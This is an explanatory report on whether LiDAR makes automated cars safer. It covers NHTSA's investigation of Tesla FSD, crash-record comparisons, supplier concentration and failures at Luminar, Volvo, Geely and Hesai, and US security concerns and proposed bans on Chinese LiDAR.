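The regulator then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the last step before it either closes an investigation or seeks a recall. According to NHTSA (2026), the aim is to find out whether FSD can detect when its cameras' view is poor and warn the driver early enough. A camera-only system could in principle pass that test by handing control to the driver sooner, but a driverless car has no driver to take over.

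In a July 2026 letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, NHTSA asked Tesla for everything related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". It also asked how far the hardware in each version since 2020 can detect objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and how many miles Teslas drive each month in each mode. The answers could be very useful because Tesla has sold otherwise similar cars with and without radar.

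Musk's private views on radar may have been less absolute than his public ones. According to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), which draws on Electrek's reporting, he acknowledged in a private message that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone. At the time, he maintained that no radar was good enough.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including the one about the radar document. The agency had therefore reached no conclusion by the start of autumn.

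If NHTSA finds a defect, it will be evidence against relying on cameras alone, but not necessarily evidence for LiDAR. LiDAR should help with glare because it detects reflections of its own laser light. But in the fog model described earlier, a LiDAR's range was shorter than the visibility. Radar passes through fog much more easily, so it may be the better remedy there.

### Tests on closed roads

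Testers can compare cars on a closed road by putting them in front of the same obstacle. In July 2025 the Chinese car website Dongchedi tested 36 models with driver assistance in six dangerous motorway situations, some of them at night. No car passed all six. Two Teslas, the Model 3 and the Model X, did best with five passes each, ahead of many cars with LiDAR.

This is good evidence that LiDAR does not guarantee good driving. It is weaker evidence about which car is best, because six situations are a small sample. A car with a 70% chance of passing each one would pass five or six 42% of the time and three or fewer 26% of the time, so two equally good cars could easily end up far apart in the ranking.

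In contrast, a test by the American YouTuber Mark Rober in March 2025 favored LiDAR. A Tesla using Autopilot, an older system than FSD, hit a child-sized dummy in thick artificial fog and again in heavy artificial rain, then drove through a wall painted to look like the road ahead. A car with LiDAR stopped each time. But the LiDAR manufacturer Luminar supplied that car, and Rober chose situations likely to fool a camera, including a painted wall, which few drivers will ever encounter.

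### Why the records don't isolate the sensor

Setting Waymo's record beside Tesla's shows how many things change along with the LiDAR:

| | Waymo | Tesla robotaxis | Tesla FSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | LiDAR, radar and cameras | Cameras | Cameras |
| Who watches the road | Nobody in the car | Nobody in the car | The driver |
| Where | Mapped areas of several cities | Limited areas, including Austin | Almost any road, at any speed |
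| Published miles used here | 270 million | 380,000 | None by month and mode |
| Crash records | Any contact that causes damage | Any contact that causes damage | May miss some severe crashes |

The cameras differ as well, so a Waymo car with its LiDAR removed would still not be a Tesla.

Software can outweigh all of this, as it did in Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, where the LiDAR had detected the pedestrian in time.

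### What carmakers have chosen

Carmakers disagree about whether to use LiDAR. Their choices might reveal something about safety, because they know more about their own crashes than they publish. The Chinese company XPeng has dropped LiDAR and now relies on cameras, and Volvo has also stopped offering it. Rivian, however, plans to put LiDAR in employees' R2s in late 2026 and customers' in 2027, and says the sensor now costs it only a few hundred dollars.

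BYD, China's largest electric-car maker, sells its God's Eye driver-assistance system with and without LiDAR. At an event on 28 May 2026, it promised to cover accidents for customers with God's Eye A or B, which include LiDAR, but not for those with God's Eye C, which doesn't. This account comes from Yang Xinlin, the LiDAR industry insider interviewed by 雷峰网, who sees the difference in coverage as proof of the sensor's value.

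BYD's promise suggests that it expects the LiDAR versions to cause few enough accidents that it can afford to pay for them. But the A and B versions also have more powerful computers and go into more expensive cars, whose owners may drive differently. The offer also gives customers a reason to buy the more expensive version. BYD would have to publish accident rates for all three versions before anyone could judge how much the LiDAR contributes to safety.

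Some design choices are plainly about marketing. Yang mentions the Dongfeng eπ M8, whose LiDAR is hidden from view. Its designers added a small bump with a blue light to the roof so that people could tell the car had LiDAR. Buyers evidently like LiDAR, but they have no better crash data than anyone else, so their preference doesn't show that it makes cars safer.

Insurers may eventually have evidence on this question. The investor Zhang Xianglei expects Chinese insurers to charge less for cars with several kinds of sensor within three to five years, if those cars turn out to have fewer accidents, which is still an open question. In his example, a saving of 500 yuan a year comes to 5,000 yuan over a car's ten-year life, several times the price of the LiDAR. At 1,000 yuan per sensor, even a saving of 100 yuan a year would pay for it.

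### A fair comparison

A fair test would use two versions of the same car, one with LiDAR and one without. The same team would develop the software for both, with equal time, data and computing power. Unplugging the LiDAR would not fairly test a camera-only car, because software trained with both sensors can fail completely without LiDAR data. The team would assign the cars to trips at random, in the same areas and at the same hours, and count crashes the same way for both.

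The distance required depends on how much difference the LiDAR makes. The figures in the table apply if the LiDAR version has Waymo's crash rates up to March 2026 and the test has an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

| If removing the LiDAR... | Miles needed with each version |
|---|---|
| doubles injury crashes | 35 million |
| raises injury crashes by 20% | 610 million |
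| doubles crashes with serious injury or death | 1.8 billion |

Waymo could cover the first distance within months, but it would have to send out cars that it believes are less safe. It could more safely replay recorded drives through a camera-only version of the software and count the hazards that version misses or detects too late. Replays can't show every consequence, because a car that detected less might have driven more slowly. They would still give a first estimate of how often blinded cameras matter, which Dolgov's argument depends on.

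Rivian may provide the closest thing to a public experiment. From 2027, R2s with and without LiDAR should be on the road at the same time, both running Rivian's software. But the cars with LiDAR will also get a new Rivian computer chip, RAP1, so a lower crash rate could come from better processing rather than LiDAR.

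## What happens when few companies make the sensor?

Four Chinese companies supplied about 95% of the LiDARs that carmakers installed in China in the first half of 2026. Two of the best-known American manufacturers no longer exist as independent companies. When a supplier fails, its customers can end up with a sensor that does nothing. One fault at a large supplier can also affect tens of thousands of cars.

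### How falling prices thinned out the suppliers

In 2019 Velodyne accused Hesai and RoboSense of taking its technology, and a year later it reached a licensing deal with Hesai, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*. The deal did not protect Velodyne's market, and in February 2023 the company merged with Ouster, another American LiDAR company.

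Luminar, based in Florida, lasted longer. Its 2020 stock-market listing valued it at about $3.4 billion. Its sensors used the 1,550-nanometre wavelength, which needs more expensive detectors, and sold for $500 to $1,000 in 2023. By 2025 Hesai's average price was about $260. Luminar filed for bankruptcy in December 2025, and two months later its rival MicroVision bought the remaining assets for $33 million, about 1% of the 2020 valuation. Price contributed to the failure, as did the founder's resignation in May 2025 after an ethics investigation and the loss of Volvo, Luminar's most important customer, that November.

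The surviving companies depend on high sales volume. Hesai made a gross profit of roughly 550 yuan per LiDAR in the first half of 2026. At that margin, a company would have to sell more than 1.4 million LiDARs a year to cover a research budget the size of Hesai's in 2025. Hesai's net income was only about 112 yuan ($17) per LiDAR, based on the 70.6 million yuan and 628,275 LiDARs reported in ChinaTechNews' *Hesai Group Reports Second Quarter 2026 Unaudited Financial Results* (2026).

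### The Chinese share and the world share

The headline of the 金融界 article on the Sigmaintell study gives Chinese companies 95% of the world market, but the figures in the article are for installations in China:

| Supplier | Share in China, first half of 2026 | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Hesai | 36.8% | 913,000 |
| Huawei | 19.7% | 489,000 |
| Seyond | 19.7% | 489,000 |
| RoboSense | 18.8% | 466,000 |
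| All others | about 5% | 124,000 |

Carmakers worldwide installed more than 3.3 million LiDARs in the same period, about three quarters of them in China. The four companies' sales in China alone made up about 71% of the world market. They also export, so their total share must be higher. This is consistent with a US House committee's estimate that Chinese companies hold about 80% of the world LiDAR market.

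Even if the lower figure is correct, buyers have few alternatives. If Hesai stopped shipping, the other three companies would have to raise their deliveries in China by 63% to make up for the loss.

### Volvo's unused LiDAR

Volvo began working with Luminar in 2018. In 2020 it announced that a self-driving feature for motorways would use Luminar's sensor, and it later made LiDAR standard on the EX90, an electric SUV it presented in 2022. Volvo said the sensor could detect a pedestrian 250 m away and a tyre on a dark road 120 m away. A car travelling at 120 km/h can stop within 120 m on dry asphalt but not on wet. Volvo estimated that LiDAR could reduce crashes causing death or serious injury by up to 20%.

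Customers began receiving the EX90 in 2024 with the LiDAR installed but inactive. Volvo planned to add the safety functions later through software updates. Luminar later told the bankruptcy court that Volvo had meanwhile cut its expected sensor purchases by three quarters. In November 2025 Volvo dropped LiDAR as standard equipment from the 2026 EX90 and the ES90 saloon. Volvo accused Luminar of failing to meet its contract, and Luminar claimed damages from Volvo.

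In summer 2026 Volvo gave up on the LiDAR functions and offered owners of both models money instead, according to Interia's *Klienci Volvo dostaną odszkodowanie. Znika ważny element wyposażenia*. Owners in Norway will get €1,800 each (Jin, 2026, *Volvo отказалась от лидаров, Маск*). Ханас (2026) reports in *Новые электромобили Volvo будут выходить без иновационной опции* that Volvo will also gradually stop collecting data from the LiDARs in cars it has already delivered.

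The owners lost a safety improvement that Volvo had promised, but their cars still have cameras and radar. The functions never reached customers, so nobody can now check the 20% estimate on the road.

The Norwegian payment is more than ten times the price of a forward-facing LiDAR in China, but Volvo would probably have had to retrain its software to fit a cheaper sensor. Any carmaker whose supplier disappears has the same problem with repairs. A car may stay in use for 15 years, and during that time someone has to supply replacement sensors and fix security flaws in their firmware.

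### One damaged chip, 93,000 cars

Volvo's sister company Geely had a different problem, with a fast-growing supplier. In August 2026 it recalled 92,915 cars because variation in a supplier's manufacturing process might have damaged a power chip inside the LiDAR, according to *吉利召回超9.29万辆汽车* (孙, 2026).

In 18,878 of the cars, all Galaxy M9 SUVs, driver assistance could switch itself off or refuse to start. In the other 74,037, sold under the Lynk & Co brand, it could stay on but fail to recognise certain objects, warn about them or respond properly. The Lynk & Co fault is more dangerous because a driver who thinks the system is working has less reason to brake.

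RoboSense made the LiDARs in the Lynk & Co cars, according to 凤凰网's *吉利召回两批车辆合计近9.3万辆，涉事激光雷达来自速腾聚创* (2026). Owners had been complaining since June about warnings that the front LiDAR had failed, and dealers told several of them that the whole unit needed replacing. Geely's remedy was also to replace the LiDAR, free of charge. It also monitors the cars remotely for early signs of the fault so it can call owners in before the sensor fails.

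The Chinese newspaper 经济观察报 describes this as the country's first large recall caused by LiDAR and names RoboSense as the supplier for all the affected models. If RoboSense did supply them all, the recall covers about a tenth as many LiDARs as it sold in 2025. Replacing them all at 1,000 yuan each would cost 93 million yuan, nearly as much as the 104 million yuan RoboSense earned in its first profitable quarter. The recall notice attributes the fault to the manufacturing process and does not link it to the price war or to reduced testing.

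Software faults can spread further and faster. The firmware error that disrupted several US driverless fleets for more than a day appears to have been a leap-year bug, which struck on 29 February 2024. The Next Web's *The Pentagon calls this Chinese firm a military company* reports that it froze every Hesai sensor that day. That may be an exaggeration, because Hesai had sold more than 300,000 LiDARs by then, most for ordinary cars, and Begeek's *Le lidar chinois s’impose dans l’automobile américaine, mais à quel prix ?* (2026) mentions only customers' driverless vehicles. David Li, Hesai's chief executive, says the company fixed the bug within a day.

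### The American security concern

Some US politicians fear that someone could deliberately cause a failure like the leap-year bug. Hesai's customers include the driverless-taxi company Zoox, the driverless-lorry developers Kodiak and Waabi, and the delivery company Nuro. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, argues that Chinese LiDARs collect sensitive data and could disrupt transport "at the touch of a button" (Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Cosponsors the SAFE LiDAR Act* (2026)).

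Omer Keilaf, chief executive of the Israeli manufacturer Innoviz, also warns that someone could disable the sensors on a large scale, or compress their data and send it out through a cellular chip. Innoviz competes with Hesai and would gain from a ban.

Hesai's David Li dismisses these fears as fiction. By his account, a Hesai LiDAR keeps none of the data it collects and has no means of communicating with anyone, and the Chinese government has no stake in the company. Critics point to Hesai's US securities filing, which warns that the government "may influence or intervene in our operations at any time", quoted in a letter published by Senator Rick Scott's office. Chinese companies listed in the US routinely include such warnings, so this one is weak evidence about Hesai itself. CSIS's *Mapping a Trade Tool Kit for National and Economic Security* describes reported links between Hesai and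 a state-owned military electronics company, which Hesai denies. It also cautions that unsubstantiated conjecture can raise tensions without making the US safer.

The table separates what has already happened from what might:

| Concern | Demonstrated | Possible |
|---|---|---|
| Many sensors stop at once | The 2024 leap-year bug stopped driverless vehicles for about a day | Someone triggers a shutdown deliberately |
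| The sensor reports a false scene | Malware planted by a Duke University laboratory added a phantom person or hid a real one | An attacker gets such malware into cars on the road |
| Data reach China | The House committee cites Chinese connected vehicles, not LiDARs | A LiDAR sends data through the car's connection or a hidden radio |
| Supplies stop | Luminar went bankrupt | China restricts exports or firmware support |

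Secretly copying everything a LiDAR measures would be difficult. Hesai's OT128 produces 3.45 million points per second, or about 25 gigabytes an hour at two bytes per point, and a carmaker that monitored its network should notice that much data. But a single scan is only about 0.7 megabytes, the size of a small photograph, so occasional scans of a port or a military base would be much easier to hide.

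Li's reply also doesn't address all of the shutdown risk. A sensor that cannot communicate with anyone can still stop working on a particular date, as the leap-year bug showed. Malicious code could cause the same failure on a chosen date, and it could arrive in an ordinary firmware update. This is true of any manufacturer's sensor, so the dispute is mainly about whether Hesai can be trusted to write the code.

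An independent inspection could help settle the matter. In August 2026, TechCrunch reported that the Idaho National Laboratory, part of the US Department of Energy, was looking for security flaws in Chinese LiDARs. Its two unnamed sources said one or more companies in the electric and self-driving vehicle industry were paying for the work, according to Gizmodo. The laboratory refused to discuss the work, and General Motors, Ford, Rivian and several other companies said they knew nothing about it. The reports gave no findings. Even a clean result would apply only to the firmware tested, which the next update could change.

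### What US law allows

American companies can still put Chinese LiDARs in their vehicles. The main restrictions apply to the government, and Congress is considering wider ones:

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Effect on LiDAR |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's "Chinese military companies" list | In force | Bars defence contracts with Hesai, RoboSense and Huawei |
| Commerce Department rule on connected cars | Issued in 2025 | Bans Chinese connectivity hardware, but not LiDAR |
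| SAFE LiDAR Act | Bill | Would ban LiDAR from companies based in or controlled from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea |
| Securing Infrastructure from Adversaries Act | Bill | Would stop the Department of Transportation from using Chinese LiDAR |
| Connected Vehicle Security Act | Bill | Would ban vehicles, software and hardware linked to China; the effect on LiDAR depends on the final definitions |

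The Pentagon's list will have a wider effect from 2027, when defence contractors can no longer supply certain products that contain goods from listed companies, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026).

Hesai has challenged its place on the list and partly succeeded. In August 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that the Pentagon had violated Hesai's right to due process by relisting it in October 2024 without first showing it the unclassified evidence and letting it respond (*Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026)). The court did not decide whether Hesai is a military company. It left the listing in place while the Pentagon repeats the process, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网. The Pentagon had already put Hesai on a new list in June.

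The Connected Vehicle Security Act has advanced furthest recently. A Senate committee approved it in July (Roll Call's *Bill to ban certain Chinese cars approved by Senate panel* (2026)), but the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, warned that it needed substantial changes to become law (*US senators clash over scope of Chinese connected-vehicle ban* (Li, 2026)). On 3 December, its House and Senate sponsors announced that they had agreed on a version (Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026)).

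### What a ban would cost

A ban on Chinese LiDAR would reduce the risk of sabotage by a Chinese manufacturer, but it would probably leave more American cars without the sensor. Sigmaintell expects carmakers to install about 7.2 million LiDARs worldwide in 2026. If Chinese companies supply 80% of them, other companies will supply about 1.4 million. Americans buy roughly 16 million new cars and light trucks a year, so even if all 1.4 million went to the US, fewer than one new vehicle in ten would get one.

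Other manufacturers would expand if a ban guaranteed them customers, though their prices would probably be higher for some years. Critics argue that Chinese prices depend on state subsidies, which Hesai denies. If the critics are right, those prices could also rise suddenly when the subsidies end.

It is hard to estimate how much a ban would reduce safety, because no crash data isolate what LiDAR contributes. The effect would also differ between vehicles. A carmaker could sell a driver-assistance system that uses only cameras and radar, as Volvo now does, but a driverless-taxi company whose software depends on LiDAR would have to switch to a different LiDAR.

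A ban also wouldn't protect against ordinary faults. With fewer suppliers, more American vehicles might share the same sensor, and a leap-year bug in American firmware would stop them just as effectively. The danger in a mass failure depends mostly on what the cars do next. If they all detect the fault and pull over, they will badly disrupt traffic, but if their backup relies on the same failed part, many could crash at once.

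Carmakers can reduce that danger whichever country the sensor comes from. As well as updating a few cars at a time, they can control firmware updates themselves and test each one with the clock set forward, which would probably have exposed the leap-year bug. A fleet operator can also fit half its vehicles with one supplier's sensor and half with another's, so that one bad update stops only half the fleet, but it must then train and test its software for both sensors.

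Rivian's chief executive, RJ Scaringe, said in March 2026 that the company was discussing making LiDARs in the US with Chinese technology, possibly through a joint venture. An American factory would make it harder for China to cut off supplies, but it would do little about hidden code unless Rivian could also inspect the firmware and build it from source code.
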